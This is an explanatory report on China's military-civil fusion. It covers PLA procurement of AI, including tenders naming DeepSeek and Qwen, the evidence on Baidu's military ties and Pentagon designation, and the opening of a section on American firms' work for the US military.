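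The channels suggest that Kania and Laskai are right about the law and about most everyday business. A government that could order companies to hand over technology would have little need for investment funds or simpler licences, and no reason to shut out firms with foreign shareholders, which include some of China's most capable. But Pence and Pompeo were closer to the truth about what happens when the state badly wants something. Kania and Laskai accept that officials can force a company to give up a technology without any law, and a shorter CNAS article (2021) acknowledges that Chinese companies have several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military.

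The two sides also mean different things by "available". Kania and Laskai argue that a state cannot build a modern weapon by force, because thousands of suppliers must cooperate for years. This argument is convincing for a fighter jet but less so for AI, because a trained model is a file that a company could copy for the PLA in an afternoon. Adapting the model to military radio and keeping it up to date would take willing engineers, so the state can probably compel a company to hand over a model much more easily than to do the years of work that make it useful.

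Some of their evidence is dated. They describe the ride-hailing company Didi giving regulators printouts of user data instead of usable files, and Tencent and Alibaba at first refusing to share data for a government credit-scoring programme. Soon after they published, the government became much harsher with these companies. Regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021 for abusing its market power, and Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2022 for breaking data laws. Neither fine was for refusing to help the PLA, but both would make an executive more wary of offending any part of the state.

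The secrecy since 2019 makes the dispute harder to settle. The *Diplomat* article makes a convincing case that China hid the policy rather than abandoning it, but a government may hide a failing policy as well as a working one. The best recent evidence is mixed. McFaul and colleagues found that firms with no declared state ownership won many of the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, while in 2026 Liao and Arostegui still described the divide between the military and private companies as deeply entrenched. Both can be true if many small firms now sell to the PLA while most large consumer technology companies keep some distance from it.

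Chinese planners took several of these ideas from the United States. The PLA's contests resemble those of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and Kania and Laskai report that Chinese experts consider the United States the country with the highest level of fusion. Chinese officials have therefore called American criticism hypocritical.

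The comparison with the United States is fair for contests, funds and fast purchasing, but much weaker for companies' ability to refuse government demands. An American company that objects can sue or complain to the press. A Chinese company that wants to avoid military work is better off giving a routine reason, such as a staff shortage or a complication with a foreign shareholder, so outsiders can't reliably count how often Chinese companies refuse.

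## What the Chinese military buys and from whom

The PLA publishes many of its unclassified purchases online, so outsiders can count some of the Chinese companies that do military work, though they can't reliably count those that avoid it. For a September 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded from January 2023 to December 2024. They found that 3,789 organisations bid for at least one of these contracts, 1,560 won at least one, and 338 won two or more. Among those 338, companies with no declared state ownership won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received the most money.

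### How the researchers found the contracts

McFaul and colleagues first searched for notices that might concern AI, using Chinese keywords such as "machine learning", "target recognition" and "unmanned". They then classified these notices by checking the project titles against a longer set of keywords, some suggesting that a project involved AI and some suggesting that it didn't. Separately, they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each notice according to their definition of "AI-related". They accepted the result when the two methods agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided. They also used the model to extract the winner, the price and the competing bids, and checked a subset of its output by hand.

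Their definition is broad. It covers software that learns or helps with decisions, hardware that may carry or run such software, and any collection, processing or labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "simulation". A contract for a fairly ordinary server could match a keyword and meet the definition, and nobody would read it unless it was in the subset. The 2,857 notices therefore represent purchases that could support military AI, and some may involve very little of it.

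The contracts are also a tiny part of what the PLA spends. About three-quarters of the notices list a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of China's military budget run to several hundred billion dollars a year. The notices don't include classified contracts.

A set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing too, so the two years can be compared fairly only from May to December. The PLA published 1,039 notices in those months in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024. That is a rise of 20.2% (210 divided by 1,039), not the 16% that McFaul and colleagues report. They may have divided by the 2024 figure instead, which gives 16.8%. They correctly calculated a 12.5% rise in total value, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The number of contracts grew faster than their total value, so the average contract probably became a little smaller, unless more of the 2024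 notices left out the price.

### State firms and private firms

McFaul and colleagues divided the 338 repeat winners into three groups. State-owned enterprises are companies that report being owned by the state or overseen by a state firm. Research institutions are usually universities or institutes. Nontraditional vendors are companies that report no state ownership. The table's counts of state-owned enterprises and the contracts they won are calculated from other figures in the study.

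| | State-owned enterprises | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers with two or more contracts | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total recorded value | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value, where recorded | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Contracts with no recorded value | 21% | 36% | 22% |

State-owned enterprises received 63% of the contract value recorded in the table, which supports the argument that they dominate. Their average contract was more than four times as large as a nontraditional vendor's. Over the two years, the average state-owned enterprise received about $6 million and the average nontraditional vendor about $415,000. CETC, the military electronics maker, won 90 contracts from 155 bids, the most of any state-owned enterprise. One of its institutes, in Nanjing, won a $5.1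 million contract for a big-data system, about 30 times the size of a nontraditional vendor's average contract. More than half of the state-owned enterprises' money went to research institutes and laboratories like this one, which belong to the arms makers and do much of their technical work.

The argument that private firms are central is stronger when based on the number of contracts rather than their value. The vendors won nearly half of the contracts in the table and made up 72% of the suppliers. Price may also be a poor guide to a contract's importance. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a $170,000 algorithm for recognising ships could end up in hundreds of drones, while a much larger contract might pay mostly for equipment.

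The two arguments are compatible, because the first is about where most of the PLA's money goes and the second is about how many companies it can turn to. Losing CETC would matter much more than losing a typical vendor, but the PLA could lose dozens of vendors and still have many suppliers to choose from for small projects.

Secret contracts probably go mostly to trusted state suppliers, so the published notices make private firms look more important than they are. Relying on companies to report their own ownership has the same effect, because a firm that hides its state parent is counted as a vendor. McFaul and colleagues say that many vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

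The state firms' lead in money is less secure than the table suggests, because the table doesn't categorise every contract. More than 1,200 organisations won just one contract each, and the recorded value outside the table is about $148 million. If all of that went to private companies, they would have received about $249 million in total, slightly more than the state firms. That is unlikely, since some of the one-time winners must be universities or state firms.

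McFaul and colleagues also found that vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63% for state-owned enterprises. They think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition, although they warn that the notices list only the three most competitive bids. The rates also cover only organisations that won at least two contracts, which leaves out about 2,000 bidders that won nothing. If most of those were small private companies, the success rate of private bidders as a whole was much lower than 61%.

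### Who the vendors are

iFlytek Digital had the most contracts of any vendor, with 20. They included a decision-support system and a system for processing and translating speech, which was close to what the hypothetical Chengdu company hoped to sell. Until 2021, iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek, one of the first four members of the national AI team. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares to a group ultimately owned by iFlytek executives. iFlytek could accurately say that it doesn't own the supplier, but the people who run the two businesses are still connected. This is the study's clearest case of a well-known Chinese AI company with close ties to a regular PLA supplier.

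Most vendors are much less famous. They are typically small specialists that don't train frontier models. Two-thirds were founded after 2010. Of the 214 firms whose shareholders had committed less than $10 million in capital, all but six were vendors. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, won contracts including one worth $222,111 for a simulator to train drone operators. Chengdu JOUAV won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related equipment. Only five of the suppliers are headquartered in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

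Some of the military's private suppliers have close ties to the state. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the TB-001, a medium-sized armed drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned arms industry selling the PLA a complete weapon. Military-civil fusion is meant to produce companies like Tengden.

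Civilian universities also sell to the PLA. Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although a tracker run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated its military ties low-risk. One of the university's projects was software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

### What the PLA asks for

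An award notice names the winner but often gives few details about the product. Requests for proposals, in which a PLA unit describes what it wants and invites bids, give many more. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, using the same sorting method. They concentrated on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips for later work.

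Some requests were for weapons and intelligence work. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to identify submarines from sonar data, find camouflaged people in images, or work out a satellite's orbit. One request was for a deepfake system that would let operators put one person's face on another's body, using a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another unit asked for tools to detect deepfakes.

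Other requests were for routine security or monitoring people, possibly including the PLA's own soldiers. One called for a security system with more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. A request for phone inspection included searching WeChat and Alipay payment records for signs of gambling. One unit wanted a language model to monitor the internet for early signs of an infectious disease.

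Probasco and colleagues noticed an emphasis on finding ships, submarines and satellites, areas where the United States has military advantages. They also saw a strong interest in software that helps commanders make decisions, which they connect with the PLA's low confidence in its own officers' judgement. But they didn't count requests by type, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. Their study is therefore good evidence of the range of things the PLA wants, but much weaker evidence of how it divides its effort among them.

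Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave contractors only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is experimenting and expects little from any single purchase. If so, a failed project costs little, and a company can quickly find out whether its product works for soldiers. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies even when their technology is better.

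Nobody outside the project can easily check these findings, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents, which they considered sensitive. They also state that a request does not show whether anyone supplied a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a reliable success rate, because the requests include early announcements of what a unit intends to buy as well as formal tenders.

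### Requests for DeepSeek and Qwen

Both CSET datasets end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. The best evidence on PLA procurement after that is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools using DeepSeek's models. These are a very small share of the total, since the PLA's procurement site publishes about 25,000 notices a day. But few other commercial products are likely to have spread through military tenders so soon after release.

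Private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools. Cheung and Lau's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker in a coal-mining region of northern China. The company has clearance for classified projects, though the military has barred it from procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Its machines run mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips. 100 Trust is an integrator, meaning it assembles hardware and software from several makers into a working system for the customer. It can charge the PLA for the computers and installation without paying DeepSeek, whose model is free to download.

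In October 2025 Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen. This partly confirms the Jamestown findings, but the two studies are not fully independent because Jamestown gave Reuters its study before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

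PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology claim that its design cuts training energy by roughly 40% compared with models of GPT-4's class. Another Chinese paper puts its size at about an eighth of GPT-4's, small enough for some drones. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training energy, so both comparisons rest on estimates. Researchers at an army artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They think its V3 model suits such vehicles better but reasons less well and sometimes recommends dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators found that DeepSeek's response times varied and that tests were too small to give much confidence in the results.

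The more recent documents mention more models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by McFaul and Bresnick in April 2026, describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third combined DeepSeek with equipment for propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick said a full study of the PLA's purchases of language models was forthcoming. It was not among the newest reports on CSET's website in early October 2026, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. The public evidence on language models is therefore still largely selected examples, without a count like the one for 2023 and 2024.

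Two committees of the US House of Representatives added further examples on 20 November 2026. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) reports that the earliest was an October 2024 notice for GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) to run on a military office network. In May 2026 the PLA sought comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from another Chinese company, MiniMax, on an internal network with no internet connection. That July it wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. By 2026 some PLA units wanted several models on the same machines, as many businesses do, so Reuters' count of twelve tenders to one in 2025 does not establish a lasting preference for DeepSeek over Qwen.

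### From a request to a system in use

The claim that the Chinese military "uses DeepSeek" needs different evidence from the claim that DeepSeek "works with" the military. News reports often treat these documents as proof of one or the other.

| Claim | What would establish it | How strong the public evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA asks for a particular model | A published request that names the model | Strong for DeepSeek, with several examples for Qwen and a few for GLM, Kimi and MiniMax |
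| An integrator installs an open-weight model for the PLA | A contract award, then proof of delivery | Good for awards, weak for deliveries |
| The model's maker sells to the PLA | A contract with the maker, or a payment to it | Good for iFlytek Digital's speech and decision systems, absent for DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| The PLA uses the system in its work | Records of use, or observation by outsiders | Some evidence for hospitals and trials, none for a combat operation |

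In the strongest claim about DeepSeek, a US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had willingly helped China's armed forces and intelligence agencies and would probably keep doing so. Such help would go well beyond the PLA downloading a free model. The tenders can't prove it, because a unit can name DeepSeek in a tender without the company knowing. The State Department may have secret evidence, but the statement to Reuters included none.

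DeepSeek, Alibaba, Norinco (a state-owned arms maker) and the Chinese defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. Huawei declined to comment on the military's use of its chips, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the PLA's use of AI. A Chinese company could offend its own government by denying that it helped the PLA, or lose foreign customers by confirming it. Silence is therefore the safest answer whether or not the claim is true, and it is not an admission.

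The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China contains more direct evidence about Zhipu. The committees reported that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include electronic eavesdropping and cyber espionage. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they didn't say what the visitors discussed. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence they can't make public. On the public evidence, the visits are a good reason to suspect that Zhipu deals with the PLA, but they don't establish that it has sold the PLA anything.

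A PLA unit can use Qwen without becoming Alibaba's customer, as Airbnb does, so a download is little evidence about the model's maker. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States to help with customer support, and it told the House investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

Chinese military researchers have also used American models without their makers' cooperation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, some of which describe training Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models. This doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic works for the PLA, and PLA use of DeepSeek's models doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek does. Cooperation by DeepSeek is more likely, because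 Chinese officials could put pressure on it that they can't put on an American company, but it still has to be shown.

Evidence of use is harder to find because the PLA keeps most of it secret. In June 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work, which does not mean that analysts were using it. Cheung and Lau found that some trials of DeepSeek had begun. A senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute said that his team, which designs fighter jets for the PLA but is not part of it, was using DeepSeek. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

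In February 2025, Norinco presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and that can reportedly carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek's R1 model had been out for only a few weeks, so either Norinco was working with an earlier model or it added DeepSeek to a vehicle that was nearly finished. In the second case, the model may do little more than interpret spoken or written orders. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built.

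The claims about planning are even harder to judge. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the result, and the speed doesn't show that the assessments were good. Human planners would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds to finish in 48 hours, which suggests that the researchers were comparing the system with very superficial planning.

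## Baidu's work for the Chinese state and the dispute over its military ties

Baidu has worked openly with the Chinese government for about a decade, and in 2018 it set up a joint laboratory with a CETC institute that builds military command systems. The laboratory's later work is not public. Most of the other evidence critics cite concerns civilian work or PLA researchers using a chatbot that was open to everyone, so the argument that Baidu supplies the military depends heavily on this one partnership.

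### The "China Brain" proposal

Baidu itself proposed the earliest of these ties. In March 2015 Robin Li, its co-founder and chief executive, called for a huge "state-level" AI project named China Brain. He did so as a delegate to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the advisory body to which Zhu Songchun later took his AGI proposal. Perez reports in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans* that Li compared the project to Apollo, the American programme that put people on the moon. It would have covered driverless cars, medical diagnosis, data analysis and communication between people and machines, as well as drones and robots for both military and civilian use. It was unrelated to the government's later brain-research programme, also known as the China Brain Project.

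Li told reporters that the armed forces were welcome to join the project, because they had plenty of money, had done a lot to advance technology and badly wanted the latest products. He was asking for the military's support, not giving in to pressure from it. This is good evidence that Baidu's chief executive had no objection to military work in 2015, but it doesn't show that Baidu did any. The government does not seem to have launched the project as Li described it. The State Council made AI a priority four months later, but outsiders can't tell how much Li influenced that decision.

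### The national laboratory

In February 2017 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, appointed Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Baidu was to provide computing power, algorithms and data, according to Fanatical Futurist's *China guns for dominance in AI, builds out national labs* (2017). The agency also chose Baidu to set up two related laboratories.

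Baidu had data that a ministry could not easily collect for itself. The Edge Malaysia (2017) reports that in December 2016 the company organised thousands of translators to work 15 hours a day for a month. Baidu sold clients the professional translations at a bargain price and gained millions of matching English and Chinese words to train its translation software.

The Edge Malaysia doubts that national interest was Li's main motive. Baidu's revenue growth fell to about 6% in 2016 from an average of more than 30% over the previous three years, and Alibaba had overtaken it in digital advertising. Baidu had spent more than 20 billion yuan on research and development in two and a half years, mostly on AI, and needed new products to show for it. Leading a national laboratory would have helped it recruit researchers and impress customers.

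The appointment is well documented, but the laboratory's later work is much less so. In China Daily's *Baidu to lead national AI effort* (2017), an outside commentator said that AI could transform industry, services and "even the defense sectors", but this was a prediction about AI in general, not the laboratory's plans. Li Wei, one of the scientists chosen to lead the laboratory, is a more concrete link to defence. He had been president of Beihang University in Beijing, which does a great deal of military aerospace research. But Beihang also has large civilian departments, and Li Wei is a computer scientist, so his role linked Baidu to defence researchers but doesn't show that they worked together on anything military.

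Baidu's field in the national AI team, driverless cars, is also civilian. Baidu named its driverless-car platform Apollo in 2017, before joining the team later that year.

### The joint laboratory with CETC

CETC's 28th Research Institute, in Nanjing, builds command systems, the equipment and software commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces. In 2018 the institute and Baidu opened a "joint lab for intelligent command and control technology". OZY's *China's 'Civil-Military Fusion' Has Washington Worried* (2018) describes the ceremony, where the institute's head, Mao Yongqing, and the head of Baidu's cloud business, Yin Shiming, unveiled a plaque. Mao praised the partnership as military-civil fusion in practice. Yin said the two sides should combine their computing, data and "logic resources" to advance the use of new AI "in the area of defense".

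The strongest public evidence against Baidu is the statement by Yin, one of its own vice-presidents, that the work was for defence. Without that statement, the "command and control" laboratory could in principle be read as partly civilian, because the 28th Institute also makes air traffic control systems. Baidu also can't explain the partnership as something that strangers did with its products. The partnership was with a state arms maker, which is the usual way for a private company to start working with the PLA.

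No law requires companies to take part in military-civil fusion, so Baidu may have joined voluntarily. It is unclear which side first suggested the partnership.

No public record shows what Baidu supplied. Yin's job suggests that it included computing capacity, and Baidu also had speech, language and mapping software that a command system could use. Neither partner appears to have announced a budget, a product or the laboratory's closure, and there is no obvious trace of it in English or Chinese after 2018.

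Little may have happened after the ceremony. Putting up a plaque is easy, and in 2018 both partners had reason to show enthusiasm for a policy that Xi was promoting. The work may instead have continued in secret. The PLA would normally classify command software, and Chinese officials stopped talking about fusion in 2019. The silence fits both explanations about equally well, so the evidence does not establish either that Baidu builds command systems for the PLA or that the partnership came to nothing.

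### Ernie Bot and the Libya scenario

The best-known accusation against Baidu began with a research paper published in December 2023 in the Chinese journal *Command Control & Simulation*. The paper came from researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University, which belonged to the Strategic Support Force, then the part of the PLA responsible for cyber operations and space. According to Newsday, the researchers tested their experimental military AI system on two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark.

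The researchers based their example on the American attack on Libya in 2011. According to Global Times' *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link* (2024), they entered the forces and weapons of both sides, along with the desired targets, and asked Ernie Bot to predict how the Americans would fight. Newsday reports that the prompts asked for plans for the Libyan response, and TechNode describes both manoeuvres and predictions of the enemy's actions, so the researchers probably asked for both plans and predictions. Even a good answer would not have proved much, because the 2011 campaign is well documented and Ernie Bot may have been repeating what it had learned about Libya in training.

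The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the paper on 12 January 2024. It first described a "physical link" between Ernie Bot and the PLA laboratory, which suggested that Baidu had helped to set up a special connection. The newspaper later removed the phrase and said instead that the laboratory had tested its system on Baidu's model.

On Monday 15 January Baidu's shares in Hong Kong fell by more than 11.5%, their largest drop since 2022. Newsday attributed the fall to fear that the United States would impose sanctions on Baidu, as it had on the telecoms company Huawei. Baidu said the same day that it had not collaborated with the researchers who wrote the paper or with their institutions, and had not provided them with any tailored service. It said that if they had used Ernie Bot, they had used the functions available to everyone.

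Baidu also made the good point that the paper mentioned several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The denial is believable, but knowing when the researchers ran their tests and what Baidu knew would help to confirm it. Ernie Bot came out in March 2023 and opened to the general public only in August. Journals often take months to publish a paper, so the tests may have been run before then. If they were, the researchers needed early access, which Baidu gave to many other people and companies. Ernie was a closed model in 2023, so Baidu could in principle have noticed military users and blocked them. After the paper came to light, Baidu promised to follow the law but not to block such users, and Chinese law doesn't forbid a company to serve the PLA.

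In June 2025, Baidu released versions of Ernie 4.5 as open-weight models. PLA researchers have since been able to run Ernie on their own machines without Baidu seeing their prompts.

TechNode quotes a broader claim from Baidu's statement, that the company "does not provide any customized services to the military". This would be hard to reconcile with an active laboratory for command systems, unless Baidu considers CETC a company and not part of the military. The claim is in the present tense, so it would also be true if the partnership had ended by 2024. Baidu could clear this up by saying what happened to the laboratory.

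### Government business since 2018

Baidu's other known work for the state is mostly for civilian ministries and cities. In November 2018 it announced an "AI City" plan that combined driverless cars, roads fitted with sensors and software for running a city. Huanqiu's *百度世界交出AI应用成绩单 落地国民经济三大产业* (2018), a report on Baidu's annual conference, says the plan would start in Beijing and Shanghai, with Beijing serving as a model for governing a very large city. Two years later a district of Guangzhou awarded Baidu a contract worth about 460 million yuan to equip its roads for driverless cars. The evidence for this contract includes a named customer, a price and a description of the work, which the evidence for the CETC laboratory lacks.

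Baidu's robotaxis depend on the state for permission to operate. Passengers pay for the rides, but city governments decide which streets the cars may use and whether a person must sit behind the wheel. Because Baidu needs permits from dozens of local authorities, it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, even when it sells them nothing.

Baidu also has a joint laboratory with the Ministry of Emergency Management, which handles disasters and industrial accidents. A description on BestHub, a Chinese technology site, lists the laboratory's purposes as including early warning, rescue, law enforcement and "social mobilization". Law enforcement could simply mean inspecting factories, since the ministry is responsible for workplace safety. But software that combines a city's cameras, maps and records would also interest the police, and city contracts can make it hard to separate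 traffic management from surveillance.

Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, also has state customers. It won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan from the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile in 2025, and DIGITIMES (2026) reports that ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, was considering Kunlunxin's chips in 2026. American export controls make Chinese chips more valuable to both kinds of customer. According to DIGITIMES, AI accounted for most of Baidu's revenue for the first time in early 2026, with growth coming largely from cloud computing. This AI revenue comes from both public and private customers, so it doesn't show how much Baidu depends on the government.

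Police or PLA purchases of Baidu's products might appear in published tenders. Outsiders have publicised some PLA requests for language models, which mostly name DeepSeek, Qwen and a few other models. These are selected examples, so they don't rule out requests for Baidu's Ernie. A proper search of the tenders would also have to cover Baidu's subsidiaries and the integrators that resell its cloud services.

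### The Pentagon's designation

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, had already told Congress in October 2025 that Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker BYD belonged on the list, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025).

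The Pentagon explained Baidu's designation in two sentences of the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). It called Baidu "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the commission that manages state-owned companies, and a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the industry ministry. Baidu's entry does not mention the PLA, although many other companies' entries do.

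| Company | State bodies cited | PLA tie cited? | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | SASAC, industry ministry | No | None |
| Alibaba | SASAC, industry ministry | No | None |
| BYD, cars | SASAC, industry ministry | No | Tie to a fusion enterprise zone |
| BOE, display screens | Industry ministry | Yes | Located in a fusion enterprise zone |
| Chengdu JOUAV, drones | Industry ministry | Yes | A state award for specialist firms; located in a fusion enterprise zone |
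| CETC, military electronics | SASAC (its owner), industry ministry, defence-industry agency | Yes | None |

The industry ministry regulates telecoms and the internet, so every large Chinese technology company deals with it. It also oversees the agency that manages China's arms industry, along with Beihang and several other universities that do defence research. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains that affiliation with the ministry is one of the criteria Congress wrote into the law. The Pentagon could therefore be right about the law without any evidence that Baidu had sold anything to the PLA.

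The notice doesn't explain what the indirect affiliation with SASAC is. It might be the 2018 laboratory, since SASAC owns CETC. It could instead be the plan Baidu announced that same year for driverless cars with FAW, a carmaker SASAC also owns. A partnership to build cars would be a much weaker reason to call Baidu a military company.

The Pentagon didn't say that Baidu was still developing command systems with CETC, although it had an obvious reason to do so if it knew of such work. This is some evidence that the partnership had lapsed, but not strong evidence, because officials may have kept the information secret or preferred a ground that was easier to defend in court. O'Keeffe (2026) points out in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD* that fusion policy could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with business in the United States. The designation therefore adds little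 to what was already known about Baidu.

### Baidu's reply

In a statement to investors the next day, Baidu (2026) denied that it was a Chinese military company or a contributor to military-civil fusion. It also said that the list was not a sanctions list, that limits on selling to the American government would not affect its business, and that people could still trade its shares. In Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the suggestion that Baidu is a military company "entirely baseless" and promised to use every available option to get Baidu removed from the list.

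Baidu's statement to investors did not distinguish between the present and the past. In 2018 the head of the CETC institute described Baidu's work with the institute as military-civil fusion, and Baidu's vice-president stood next to him. If that work has stopped, Baidu can fairly say it is not a contributor now, but its statement did not mention the laboratory.

Baidu's American shares were down 2.1% on the afternoon of the announcement, less than a fifth of the fall caused by the mistaken report about a "physical link". By June 2026 investors had been expecting the designation for months, partly because the Pentagon had briefly posted a similar list in February. They also knew that it would not stop them from owning the shares.

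No report of a lawsuit by Baidu had appeared by early December 2026, although other companies on the list have sued. CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* reports that Alibaba sued in June, and Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports that the company later won a ruling on a related lobbying ban. The drug-services company WuXi AppTec sued within four days of the designation. Tao (2026), in *US judge's halt to Pentagon's 'military company' label on WuXi AppTec*, reports that in August a federal judge blocked its designation while the case continues.

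Baidu may be asking the Pentagon privately to remove it from the list, which would also count as using its options. It has less to gain from a lawsuit than WuXi, whose business depends on American customers. Baidu has also told investors that the list would not affect its business, so it would be awkward to ask a judge for urgent relief from serious harm. A lawsuit would also raise questions about 2018.

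The larger danger for Baidu is that the designation might lead to its removal from American stock exchanges. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* reports that a House of Representatives committee on China wants the exchanges to remove the designated companies. On 1 September Baidu (2026) announced that its Hong Kong listing had become a second primary listing, equal in status to the one on Nasdaq in New York. That would make it easier for Baidu's shares to keep trading if Nasdaq had to remove them. Other Chinese companies have made the same change to attract investors from mainland China, so the timing doesn't show that Baidu did it because of the Pentagon.

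### What would settle the question

Part of the dispute is about what "military company" means. Under US law, a company can qualify through its affiliation with a civilian ministry, and Baidu may well meet that test. Most people would take the phrase to mean a company that regularly supplies an army, and nothing public shows that Baidu does. Its laboratories, city contracts and permits show close cooperation with the state, but a company can work for a Chinese city without supplying the PLA.

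The 2018 partnership is much stronger evidence of military work than the Ernie Bot paper. Baidu agreed to help develop command technology, and Li's invitation three years earlier makes it unlikely that this was a misunderstanding by one vice-president. The paper shows only that PLA researchers could type questions into a public chatbot, so it adds little to the case against Baidu.

Baidu's agreement with CETC would answer most of the remaining questions, especially if it showed how many engineers Baidu assigned, who paid them and when the work ended. Baidu could publish those facts without revealing anything about the PLA's systems, though CETC or the Chinese government might not allow it. A contract with the PLA, or payments from CETC after 2018, would be strong evidence against Baidu's denial, while a dated announcement that the laboratory had closed would support it.

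In a case brought by the drone maker DJI, an appeals court ordered a new review in which a judge will examine the Pentagon's classified evidence for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. DJI stays on the list in the meantime. If Baidu brought a similar case, a judge could find out whether the Pentagon knows of any work for the PLA that it left out of its two sentences, even if the judge could not describe that work in public.

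## How American AI companies work with the military and the government

In 2018, the year Baidu opened its laboratory with CETC, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google gave up the contract. By 2026, Google and its main rivals had all agreed to supply AI to the American armed forces. Anthropic was the first of them to put a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but by then the Pentagon had shut it out because it refused to drop two restrictions on the use of its models.

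### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. Google worked on this software under contract. One of its executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that some of her colleagues expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

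Most of Google's employees learned about the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software was for non-offensive uses. The protesters objected that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help choose targets. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms.

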